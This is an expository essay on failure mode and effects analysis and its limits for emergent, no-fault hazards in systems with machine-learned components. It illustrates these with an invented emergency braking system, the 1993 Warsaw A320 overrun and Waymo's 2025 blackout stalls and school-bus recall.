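# The limits of failure mode and effects analysis for emergent failures in systems that use machine learning

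## How failure mode and effects analysis works

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how a product or process could go wrong. A team of engineers divides the system into parts, lists the ways each part can fail, and traces each failure upward to its effect on the whole system. Designers use the resulting table, which is sometimes hundreds of rows long, to decide what to fix first. Carmakers, aerospace firms, chip manufacturers and hospitals use FMEA.

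Engineers now also apply FMEA to ML-enabled systems, which combine ordinary software, hardware and people with at least one model trained on data. Critics argue that an FMEA table, built part by part, misses emergent failures, which are unsafe behaviours that arise from how the parts interact and don't appear in any part examined alone. Defenders reply that FMEA was never meant to be used alone and that it usefully complements methods that start from the whole system.

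### Origins

The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and documented it in 1949 as procedure MIL-P-1629, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Barsalou (2024) notes in *75 Years of FMEAs* that some writers credit Ford with creating FMEA in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were already using it.

The best-known military version is MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The criticality analysis is an added step that ranks failures by how bad and how likely they are, though many engineers now use the name FMEA for both versions. The department wrote the standard for equipment and expressly excluded software. The Reliability Analysis Center's handbook *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) still described the standard's procedures as the most widely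 accepted in military and commercial industry.

The international standard IEC 60812, whose third edition appeared in Britain as BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, human action and the interfaces between them. In June 2019, the American Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook for the car industry (AIAG, 2019). According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), suppliers with customers in both America and Europe had until then had to rate failures by two different sets of tables, which caused confusion.

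### A braking system, and some vocabulary

An invented automatic emergency braking system with five components will serve as an example. A camera detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, reports the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in each video frame. A radar detector, also trained on data, does the same from radar echoes. A tracker, ordinary hand-written software, combines their reports into one list of objects with positions and speeds. It drops an object from the list when neither detector has sent a matching report for five frames in a row. A braking planner uses the list to calculate whether the car is about to hit something and, if so, sends a brake command. A brake actuator turns the command into pressure at the wheels. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a similar forward collision avoidance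 system.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors, failures and failure modes. A fault is a defect in an item, such as a cracked solder joint in the camera or a wrong sign in the planner's code. An error is a wrong value or state, such as an object list that omits a pedestrian standing in the road. A failure occurs when an item does not perform its intended function, and a failure mode is the way it fails. For example, the actuator may build no pressure, or build it too slowly. Faults can lead to errors and errors to failures, but often they do not. A cracked joint may carry current for years, and the tracker keeps track of an object that is missed in a single frame.

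A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm in unfavourable surroundings. For example, a car that is moving at speed and will not brake for what is in its path is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether someone is crossing the road. By this definition, a system can be in a hazardous state even if no component has failed.

Reliability is the probability that an item performs its required function for a given time under given conditions, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A planner programmed to brake only for vehicles could run for ten years without a failure and still endanger pedestrians. An automatic braking system that turns on a warning light and shuts itself off as soon as a sensor reading is doubtful is unreliable, but an attentive driver is hardly worse off with it than in a car without one. FMEA comes from reliability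 engineering. The Reliability Analysis Center classed it as a reliability technique, and IEC 60812 allows its use in safety analysis but offers no specific guidance for that purpose.

FMEA is also inductive, meaning that the analyst reasons from a component's failure up to its effects, for example by asking what happens if the camera detector misses a pedestrian. Deductive analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as the car hitting a pedestrian without braking, and works down to its causes. The standard deductive method is fault tree analysis. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes it as specifying an undesired state and looking for every realistic way of reaching it. The Department of Defense let contractors begin an FMEA at the top of the system and work down. This changes the order in which they write the rows, but within each row they still reason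 from failure to effect.

### The steps

Before filling in the worksheet, the team sets the boundaries of the analysis, draws a block diagram of the system and defines what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense wanted this definition stated in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits for each output. The steps that follow are those of IEC 60812, in the order BSI lists them.

The team divides the system into elements, in as much detail as the project needs, and writes down each element's function and standard of performance. All later steps depend on this record. A failure mode is a departure from a function, so the analysis cannot include failures of a function that nobody wrote down.

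The analyst then lists the failure modes. The Department of Defense supplied a checklist: premature operation, failure to operate when required, intermittent operation, failure to stop when required, loss of output, and degraded output, plus any modes specific to the system. For the brake actuator, this checklist gives six rows with little need for judgment. The actuator can brake without a command, fail to brake on command, brake intermittently, fail to release, lose pressure halfway through a stop, or brake too weakly.

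For each failure mode, the team then records the controls already in place and traces the effects. The local effect is on the item itself and the end effect is on the whole system, and there may be levels in between. According to Sulaman and colleagues, a failure effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. After tracing the effects, the analyst looks for causes, usually one level down. The same event can therefore be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which element the analyst is examining. For example, a broken wire is a failure mode of the wiring and a cause of failure for the actuator it feeds.

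The team then rates the rows, chooses actions to address the worst ones, and rates those rows again once the actions are in place. It revises the table as long as the design changes or customers report faults. The Department of Defense conceded in the foreword to its standard that the greatest criticism of the method was its limited use in improving designs. It attributed this to analyses that came too late or were done in isolation from the designers.

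Throughout the table, an analyst traces the effects of each failure under the rule that it "is to be considered the only failure in the system". The Department of Defense attached exceptions. If nobody would notice the first failure, the analyst must also consider the combined effects of that failure and a second one. If a backup exists, the analysis must include the conditions that call for it. Contractors also had to identify combinations of failures that could be catastrophic. The rule is therefore a default, and how far a team goes beyond it depends partly on effort.

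### One complete row

Here is the worksheet row for a camera detector that misses a pedestrian, set vertically instead of horizontally to fit the page.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Camera detector |
| Function | Report every pedestrian in the camera's field of view, in every frame |
| Failure mode | Misses a pedestrian |
| Local effect | The detector's report for the frame lacks the pedestrian |
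| Effect at the next level | The object list depends on radar alone; after five frames with no report from either detector, the tracker drops the pedestrian |
| End effect | The planner sends no brake command, or sends it too late, and the car hits the pedestrian |
| Cause | Too few training images of people in dark clothing at night |
| Prevention control | Minimum requirements for the variety of training images |
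| Detection control | Tests on recorded night drives before release |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 |
| Action priority | High |
| Recommended action | Collect and label more night images, retrain, repeat the tests |

All three ratings run from 1 to 10, and higher is worse. The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019) assigns a 10 to the most severe effect, the most frequent cause, and the poorest chance of detection. Detection here means that tests catch the problem before the product reaches customers, not that a car detects a pedestrian.

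The severity rating is 10 even though the miss does no harm if the radar detector reports the pedestrian. The Department of Defense defines severity by the worst potential consequence, and the worst case here is that the radar detector doesn't report the pedestrian either. The 4 and the 6 are judgements a team might plausibly reach.

### From risk priority number to action priority

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings, so it lies between 1 and 1,000. For decades teams worked down the table from the highest RPN until time or money ran out, and some customers demanded action on every row above a fixed threshold.

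Multiplying the three ratings gives them equal weight. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) compares two failure modes. One has severity 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3; the other has 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, though the first can kill a customer and the second can at worst annoy one. The missed pedestrian also has an RPN of 240, so it would tie with the annoyance. A more basic problem is that the ratings are ranks. A severity of 10 is not necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 2, so the product does not measure anything in particular. In older practice, teams were supposed to attend to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 whatever its RPN, which was a partial remedy.

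The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority. The team looks up its three ratings in a table that covers all 1,000 combinations and reads off High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the team must either make an improvement or justify in writing leaving things as they are when the priority is High, should do one or the other when it is Medium, and need not do either when it is Low. The priority ranks the urgency of action, not the size of the risk.

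In the matrix that Barsalou prints, the missed pedestrian has a High action priority and the annoyance a Medium one. The RPN and the action priority also respond differently when a team improves a row. Suppose better night tests lower the detection rating for the missed pedestrian from 6 to 1. The RPN falls to 40, well under the commonly recommended threshold of 100, so the row would no longer be flagged. The action priority falls only to Medium. To reach Low, the team must also make the misses rare enough to lower the occurrence rating to 3.

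Barsalou checked how often the two schemes disagree by simulating 10,000 combinations of ratings. Of the 3,199 that came out High, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a team using that threshold would have passed over about 8 percent of the most urgent rows. The ratings were random, and real worksheets will have a different mix. Changing schemes affects only the order in which a team deals with its rows and does not add failure modes the team left out.

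While a design is still cheap to change, FMEA makes the team ask how every part could fail. It is good at exposing single points of failure, which are items whose loss brings down the system. Engineers can also use its rows to prepare test plans, troubleshooting guides and fault trees.

### When a component is learned

The brake actuator has a written specification for how much pressure it must deliver and within how many milliseconds of the command, but the camera detector has nothing comparable. Nobody can write rules for what a pedestrian looks like in an image, so engineers collect images, draw boxes around the people in them, and train a network to reproduce the boxes. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification for a learned component "is a set of training examples". Such a specification is always incomplete, because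 nobody can collect data for every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network's responses vary smoothly, so that an input between training examples will get a response between theirs. The function in the row above, "report every pedestrian", is what the designers want, but the network was trained only on the labelled images.

Designers also expect some errors from the start. The National Academies find that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete view (a pedestrian may be behind a parked van) and partly because learning is statistical. Training favours common cases over rare ones, and labels contain mistakes. A network can also learn an accidental regularity. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Designers therefore choose an accuracy target by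 weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the system. The tracker's tolerance for a few missed frames is one way of handling such errors.

This makes the worksheet harder to fill in. Suppose the target is that the camera detector finds 99 percent of visible pedestrians in each frame, and in tests it finds 99.2 percent. It is then unclear whether missing a pedestrian is a failure. If every miss counts, a detector that meets its target still fails many times in an hour of city driving, and "occurrence" just means its error rate. If only a drop below 99 percent counts, a single miss is acceptable performance and the row above does not belong in the table. The row is based on the first reading, which is more cautious.

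The cause column is also hard to fill in, because there is no broken part to name. A team can act on a shortage of night images if it knows about it, but it often finds out from the detector's misses. A single occurrence rating of 4 has to cover both clear noons and wet nights, although the detector's error rate may differ greatly between them. The overall error rate will also rise if the car spends more time in the conditions that were rare in training.

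## The argument that component-by-component analysis misses emergent failures

The worksheet row for the missed pedestrian starts with one component, the camera detector, going wrong. Every other row in an ordinary worksheet also starts with one component, and critics of FMEA build their argument on this:

1. Each row of an FMEA varies one item and assumes that the other items work normally.
2. Some hazards of ML-enabled systems need several deviations at once, and others need none.
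3. Such hazards therefore have no row in the table.

Some critics conclude only that FMEA alone is insufficient to show that an ML-enabled system is safe. Others go further, arguing that FMEA gives false assurance because a long table looks complete, and that other methods should replace it. Defenders who reply that FMEA was never meant to be used alone accept the first conclusion but dispute the second.

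### What makes a failure emergent

A failure is emergent if it appears in no part examined alone. A brake actuator that builds no pressure makes the whole car unsafe, but an engineer would find the defect by testing the actuator on a bench, so this failure is not emergent.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a rival method that starts from the whole system. A handbook on it (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example that does show emergence, though the failure caused only inconvenience. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had pulled the cars off. Separate tests of the ferry, the cars and the device would have found nothing wrong.

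Anyone who knew how the device worked and thought about ferries could have predicted this. Some definitions of emergence include surprise, but whether something is unexpected depends on who is looking and how hard. Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, describe emergence as new collective properties arising "unexpectedly" from the behaviour of components, yet they adopt a scale of four types of emergence and treat the two simplest as predictable, at least in principle. If emergent failures were unpredictable by definition, no method could find them in advance, and it would be unfair to criticise FMEA for missing them.

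A cascade started by one failure differs from an emergent failure. Suppose the tracker crashes. The object list is empty, the planner sends no command, the actuator stays idle and the car hits the pedestrian. Three components have not done their job, but an analyst who starts with the tracker can follow the consequences step by step. The worksheet's columns for local effect, next-level effect and end effect are there for this purpose. Critics of component-by-component analysis also separate the two kinds of failure. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, classes cascading failures as "component failure accidents" and contrasts them with "system accidents", which arise in the interactions among components.

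A failure can easily be misclassified as emergent. Leveson and Thomas list a pair of 2013 aircraft battery malfunctions among problems that did not stem from individual component failures. The aircraft had a system for venting smoke from a failed battery, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so its valves could not open. This problem began with a failed battery, however, and a careful FMEA could have found it. The rule for backups and safety devices in *MIL-STD-1629A* would require an analyst examining the smoke system to assume a failed battery and check whether the valves still have power.

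### Four kinds of disputed hazard

The hazards that critics have in mind fall into four kinds, which the braking system can illustrate.

| Kind | Example | Component failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance as designed | Every component takes as long as its specification allows, and the delays add up to a late stop | None |
| Mismatched assumptions | The tracker's five-frame limit suits misses scattered at random, but the detectors' misses come in runs | None, if the detectors meet their accuracy targets |
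| Shared errors | The camera and radar detectors both miss a person pushing a cart, because both learned from data with few such people | Two, on the same input |
| Effects of time and feedback | Hard braking tips the car's nose down, both sensors lose sight of the pedestrian, the tracker drops the pedestrian and the planner releases the brakes | None |

Suppose a car's specifications allow the detectors 150 milliseconds, the tracker 100, the planner 100 and the actuator 200. The total is 550 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7.6 metres. If the engineer who calculated the stopping distance assumed a delay of 300 milliseconds, the car will stop about 3.5 metres further on than planned, even though every component would pass its own tests.

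These kinds of hazard overlap. An error that both detectors share is also an effect of time, because it is harmless for a frame or two but dangerous once it has lasted five. A bigger table would help with only some of these hazards. It could list the shared error if it included pairs of failures, but no table of failures could list the late stop, because it happens without anything failing.

### One failure at a time

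Premise 1 is a fair description of how most teams work. *Limitations of FMEAs*, a guide from the FMEA software maker PTC, explains that analysts consider each failure mode individually and assume that everything else performs as designed. PTC warns that this gives limited insight into multiple failures, timing and sequence defects, and effects on redundant items. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for defence projects, *FMEA/FMECA*, likewise notes that analysts generally consider equipment failures one at a time and may therefore overlook important combinations. According to the ministry, the method's primary use is to verify that no single component failure can cause a catastrophic failure of the system.

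The premise is too sweeping as a description of the method as written. The Department of Defense made exceptions to its single-failure rule. It also noted that a failed safety device may do harm only if the thing it guards goes out of limits too, and told analysts to mark such double failures on the worksheet. IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), the second edition of the international FMEA standard, has a clause on common-cause failures, in which several items fail through one shared cause. It also allows a group of items to count as a single item. A team could therefore treat the two detectors as one item and write a row for "both miss the same pedestrian".

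Yet the IEC committee that wrote the 2006 edition also worked with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, on a general guide to risk assessment that is blunter about FMEA's limits. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), which has the identical text, lists as FMEA's first limitation that it can identify only single failure modes, not combinations.

One way to reconcile these documents is to note that the FMEA standards permit rows for combinations of failures, but the procedure doesn't lead an analyst to find those combinations. Its steps go through the items one at a time, and the paragraph in which the Department of Defense requires contractors to identify dangerous multiple failures gives no procedure for finding them. The braking system's five components can form 26 groups of two or more, and a team will probably write a row for the two detectors only if it already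 suspects that they share a blind spot. The third step of the argument should therefore be that a hazard requiring several failures has no row unless somebody has thought of the combination by some means other than the procedure.

The exceptions don't help with hazards that can occur without a failure, because they all concern additional failures. IEC also counts a whole system as an item, so the team could record such a hazard in a row for the entire braking system, with the failure mode "stops too late for a pedestrian". But to fill in the cause column, the team would have to do deductive analysis within the FMEA table, reasoning down from the late stop to the separate delays.

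Kaloudi and Li reach a similar conclusion about FMVEA, a variant of FMEA that adds security vulnerabilities to the failure modes. They judge that it deals only with incidents in single components and leaves out interactions. They assessed the procedure itself, through a qualitative comparison of four methods for an imagined swarm of drones, and did not measure what a team using it would find.

### Why a team cannot list every combination

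Adding the missing rows for combinations of failures soon makes the table unmanageable. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) cites a study that found 18 learned models in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Suppose each model has five failure modes. This is a modest assumption, since the Department of Defense's checklist has six before any specific to the system are added. The number of combinations in which *k* different models fail at once is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of 18, multiplied by 5 to the power *k*. The last column assumes that a team spends ten minutes on each row and works 40 hours a week.

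| Models failing at once | Calculation | Rows | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 × 5 | 90 | Two days |
| Two | 153 × 25 | 3,825 | 16 weeks |
| Three | 816 × 125 | 102,000 | Eight years |

Each model has six possible states (working, or failing in one of five ways), so if any number of models can fail at once, the 18 models have 6 to the power 18, or about 100 trillion, possible combinations of states. These figures leave out Apollo's ordinary software, hardware and driver, as well as the order in which failures occur. If order matters, the number of pairs doubles to 7,650 and the number of triples grows sixfold to 612,000.

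Even the full list of 100 trillion lines has only one in which every model is working. That line would have to cover every hazard that arises without a failure, on every road, at every speed and in all weather.

Most combinations of failures are harmless and don't need to be examined, and engineers have always relied on this. But to decide which ones to skip, the team usually has to know already about the interactions it is looking for. Tools can automate part of the work, and some combinations can be set aside safely. For example, if one failure is catastrophic by itself, the team has to deal with it anyway and can leave its combinations until later.

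For example, a team might skip pairs of unconnected components. To do this, it needs a complete map of how the components affect one another, including through the physical world. Kästner and colleagues describe a house in which separate devices control the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows. The devices may exchange no data, but the fan can blow the heater's warm air out of an open window.

A team might also skip combinations of failures that are each harmless alone, which assumes that they stay harmless together. This would remove the shared error from the list, because a miss by either the camera detector or the radar detector is harmless while the other is working.

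The team could instead skip combinations of failures that are sufficiently improbable. If each detector overlooks one pedestrian in a thousand and the errors are independent, both will overlook the same pedestrian one time in a million, so the joint failure looks negligible. If they tend to overlook the same people, the true figure could be as high as one in a thousand. Skipping improbable combinations is therefore only as reliable as the assumption of independence, which the team would have to check against data first.

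### Leveson's critique of decomposition

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more generally that the weakness of FMEA comes from dividing the system into parts, so adding rows to the table would not fix it.

Engineers have long analyzed complicated things by taking them apart, studying each piece and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas note that this works for weight, since one can weigh an object's pieces separately and add up the figures. They list four conditions for the method to succeed: each component operates independently, each behaves the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and one can examine the interactions pair by pair and combine the results into a single value. Leveson and Thomas hold that older electromechanical systems met these conditions, or came close enough, but that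 software has made systems too complex to meet them. They argue that safety depends on interactions among components, not on how each one behaves by itself.

The condition that parts behave the same alone as together is especially hard to meet in systems that use machine learning. Kästner and colleagues explain why by comparing these systems with a program that calculates taxes. Each module of the tax program has a definite right answer, so correct modules make a correct program, and repairing one module never makes the program less correct. Learned models have only levels of accuracy, and engineers can't determine from these how the models will perform together.

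Their example is a system that captions photographs, which Nushi and others studied in 2017. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second writes 500 candidate sentences using those words, and a third picks the best sentence. Given a photograph of a teddy bear, the system wrote that the bear was sitting on a computer, though there was no computer. The researchers then corrected the object list by hand, removing the computer and giving full confidence to everything that was in the picture. The new caption was worse, because it described a person holding the bear, and there was no person either.

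One photograph shows that this can happen, but not how often. The example also raises a difficulty for the last steps of an FMEA, where the team repairs a component and lowers the ratings in its row. In lowering them, the team assumes that a better component makes the system at least as safe as before. With learned components, it would have to test the whole system again to check this. Kästner and colleagues add that the problem is older than machine learning. Telephone engineers encountered it when call forwarding and call waiting, developed separately, competed for the same call on a busy line.

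Leveson and Thomas's description of FMEA is less convincing. They say it calculates a failure probability for each component and combines these into a reliability figure for the system, which is then treated as a measure of safety. Analysts don't combine the rows of an ordinary worksheet this way, and the UK Ministry of Defence states that the method provides no model for quantifying system reliability. FMEA also takes some account of interactions, since the analyst traces each failure through the other components.

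Leveson's best-known example, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, supports one half of the argument better than the other. The lander's software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled contact with the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this into the software requirements. The software began reading the sensors early to spread the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson counts this as an accident in which every component operated as specified.

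The case is good evidence that a system can be lost without a broken part, but weaker evidence that an FMEA would have missed the problem. "Premature operation" is the first entry on the Department of Defense's checklist, and an analyst who asked what would happen if a leg sensor signalled too early would have found that it led to the engine shutdown and the crash. Whether a real team would have asked depends on whether it considered noise that everybody expected to be a failure.

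Leveson and Thomas nevertheless draw the strong conclusion that decompositional analysis "cannot identify these causes of accidents" and that engineers need something different. This conclusion requires two claims that the numbered premises do not supply. One is that people who see a finished FMEA believe the system is safer than it is. That could certainly happen. The braking team could bring every row down to a Low action priority, and the car would still stop three and a half metres too late. But whether people are misled depends on how engineers and regulators read such tables, which the structure of the table cannot settle. Someone who uses the table only to rule out single points of failure, as the UK Ministry of Defence recommends, is not misled.

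The other claim is that some alternative finds both the hazards FMEA misses and the failures it catches, with an amount of effort that teams will accept. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA does this. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) accept much of the criticism of FMEA. They note that a method that breaks a system into components leaves its user to imagine how those components interact, whereas STPA models the interactions directly. But they describe FMEA and STPA as complementary, and they presented both methods to the 30 machine learning practitioners they interviewed.

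## Hazards that arise when every component performs as designed

The late stop in the braking example can occur without any failure, because each component takes only as long as its specification allows. The car industry has had an international standard for such hazards since 2022, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Its central term, functional insufficiency, means a limitation in a function's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken.

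### How SOTIF differs from functional safety

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains how its scope differs from that of ISO 26262, carmakers' existing standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers applying ISO 26262 look for random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out transistor, and systematic ones, such as a programming mistake. They assume that the intended behaviour is safe and guard against departures from it.

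The assumption suits the brake actuator, which has done its job if it builds the commanded pressure in time, but it suits the detectors less well. ISO says that a system that senses its surroundings can behave hazardously without any fault, for instance because it cannot perceive the environment correctly or copes badly with variations in sensor input. These causes, ISO adds, are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. BSI says the new standard covers "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults". Because each FMEA row starts from a departure from a function, the method's logic fits ISO 26262 better than the new standard.

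Under the ISO standard, a functional insufficiency can be an inadequate specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour, or inadequate specification or performance of an element inside it. The standard covers emergency braking but not airbags, because engineers already have trusted ways of checking airbags.

An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition occurs, meaning a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour. If the camera detector performs badly when the sun is low, a low sun is the triggering condition. Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving safely. A SOTIF team therefore looks for weaknesses together with the conditions that expose them.

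The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them, which gives four areas. For known hazardous scenarios, the team can write tests of the sensors, the planning software, the actuators and the complete vehicle. It cannot write tests for hazardous scenarios it has not thought of, so it samples by driving long distances, on roads and in simulation, and estimates the remaining risk from what it finds. Monitoring continues after the cars are on sale. The goal is to make unknown scenarios known and then reduce the risk in the hazardous ones. An FMEA does not include a search for unknown scenarios, since its worksheet contains only what its authors wrote down.

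### The overturned lorry

Suppose an overturned lorry lies across a motorway lane with its roof facing oncoming traffic. A car with the automatic braking system approaches, and its driver is looking at a phone.

An overturned lorry lying still in the road returns a strong radar echo, but so do bridges, sign gantries and manhole covers. Braking hard for all of them would cause rear-end collisions, so the designers had the radar function discard echoes from stationary objects and left those objects to the camera detector. The camera detector reports pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, but the labelling guide for its training images defines a vehicle as standing on its wheels. Both components can therefore work as designed and still fail to report the lorry.

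| Component | Requirement | Behaviour as the car nears the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detector | Report moving road users and discard stationary echoes | Discards the lorry's echo |
| Camera detector | Report 99 percent of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, as the labelling guide defines them | Reports nothing, because the guide does not cover a vehicle on its side |
| Tracker | List the objects that the detectors report | Receives no report and lists nothing |
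| Braking planner | Send a brake command if the car is about to hit a listed object | Finds no listed object ahead and sends no command |
| Brake actuator | Turn each brake command into pressure within 200 milliseconds | Receives no command and builds no pressure |

All five components meet their requirements, and the car hits the lorry without slowing down. Discarding stationary echoes is reasonable if the camera detector reports stationary objects, and limiting the camera detector to a short list of classes is reasonable if another sensor covers everything else. The insufficiency is in how the designers divided the work between the detectors, and the overturned lorry is the triggering condition.

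In an ordinary FMEA of the radar detector, the row closest to this hazard would list "reports a stationary object" as a failure mode, with unnecessary braking as its end effect. The analysis would therefore classify reporting the lorry as a failure, although the hazard arises when the detector does not report it.

The designers might try to close the gap by training the camera detector to flag anything unfamiliar. The National Academies consider this necessary for systems that operate in open surroundings, where new kinds of object appear even under the conditions the designers planned for, but they warn that novelty detection is never perfect. A network learns only the image features that its training task requires, so it may fail to flag an object that is new in some other respect. Such a detector would narrow the gap, but the team would have to test it to estimate by how much.

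### Errors within the specification

A missed pedestrian is harder to classify, because the camera detector is supposed to report pedestrians, but its target recall (the share of pedestrians present that it reports) is only 99 percent. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 pedestrians, 80 of them in wheelchairs. The detector can miss 100 pedestrians and still meet its target, even if those include all 80 wheelchair users.

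Each of those misses is a failure to perform the function listed in the worksheet, but no single miss can violate the recall target, because the target describes thousands of sightings taken together. By contrast, the brake actuator's 200-millisecond limit applies to every stop, so one slow stop violates it.

Electronics engineers face a milder version of this problem with tolerances. A resistor with a 5 percent tolerance is sound if it deviates by 4 percent. If the circuit then misbehaves, the designer is at fault for not allowing for the whole range. By the same reasoning, whoever accepted a detector with 99 percent recall took responsibility for the 1 percent of objects it misses. ISO's category of performance insufficiency lets engineers record a miss as a cause of danger without calling the detector broken.

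Even if an FMEA team cautiously counts every miss as a failure, the row will not show which pedestrians are at risk. The team will write "too few wheelchair users in the training images" in the cause column only if someone has broken the test results down by type of pedestrian. The row also does not show when a miss matters. Errors that persist or alternate can kill, as in the 2018 crash of an Uber test car.

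A team that knows nothing about the detector's weak spots will still write a row for missed pedestrians, because missing a pedestrian is a failure of the detector's function. The team can't derive a row for the lorry from the function of any component in the braking system.

### Warsaw, 1993

Hazards that involve no broken part existed before machine learning. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw and ran off the end of the runway. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) reproduces, describes the logic that delayed the aircraft's braking.

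An airliner's ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift and settle the aircraft onto its wheels, and its thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow it down. Deploying either in flight could be disastrous, so the designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground, which they had to define using quantities that sensors can measure. The spoilers would extend only if each main landing leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both legs.

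At Warsaw the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the aircraft did not meet the designers' definition of being on the ground, even though its right wheels were on the runway, and the crew could not override the lock. Once the left leg took weight, the spoilers and reversers worked at once, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

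The lock contributed to the accident even though it worked as specified. A tailwind and considerable wear on three of the four main tyres also contributed, as did the aircraft's speed, which was about 20 knots higher than recommended when it crossed the start of the runway.

An FMEA of the landing gear could well have included the correct end effect, that the spoilers and reversers stay locked if the left leg's sensor gives no signal. But the analysis would have listed a broken sensor or wire as the cause, and the occurrence rating would have been based on how rarely those break. At Warsaw, a working sensor correctly registered that the left leg bore no weight. How often that happens depends on weather and piloting, which a sensor's failure rate does not measure.

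### Waymo's stalled robotaxis and the school buses

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. Waymo explained a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

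An example with invented numbers illustrates how a precaution can have this effect. Suppose a city has 500 cars and 20 remote employees, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On a normal evening each car sends one request an hour, or about eight a minute in total, and waits are short. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request every ten minutes. The employees initially receive 50 requests a minute but can answer only 20. The queue grows until 300 cars are waiting, because the 200 still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which the employees can handle. Each waiting car is stopped for about 15 minutes, perhaps in the middle of an intersection.

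An analyst examining one car would find nothing wrong with this design, since a cautious car should stop and request help when its software cannot decide what to do. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to untangle if the company treats each car as independent.

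According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. The authority also counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report that Waymo ran hundreds of cars in the city, unless some cars stalled more than once. A manager told ABC7 News that Waymo's remedy is to notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark intersections without contacting anyone (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

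The blackout shows how cars that work properly can create a hazard in large numbers, but it is an imperfect example of a hazard without failures. The power supply failed, and the remote assistance service arguably failed too when it fell behind. In its account, Waymo also does not trace the requests to any learned component.

A Waymo recall from the same month is a better example. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the problem. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on past the flashing red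 lights. The sensors were fully functional throughout. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software in all 3,067 cars.

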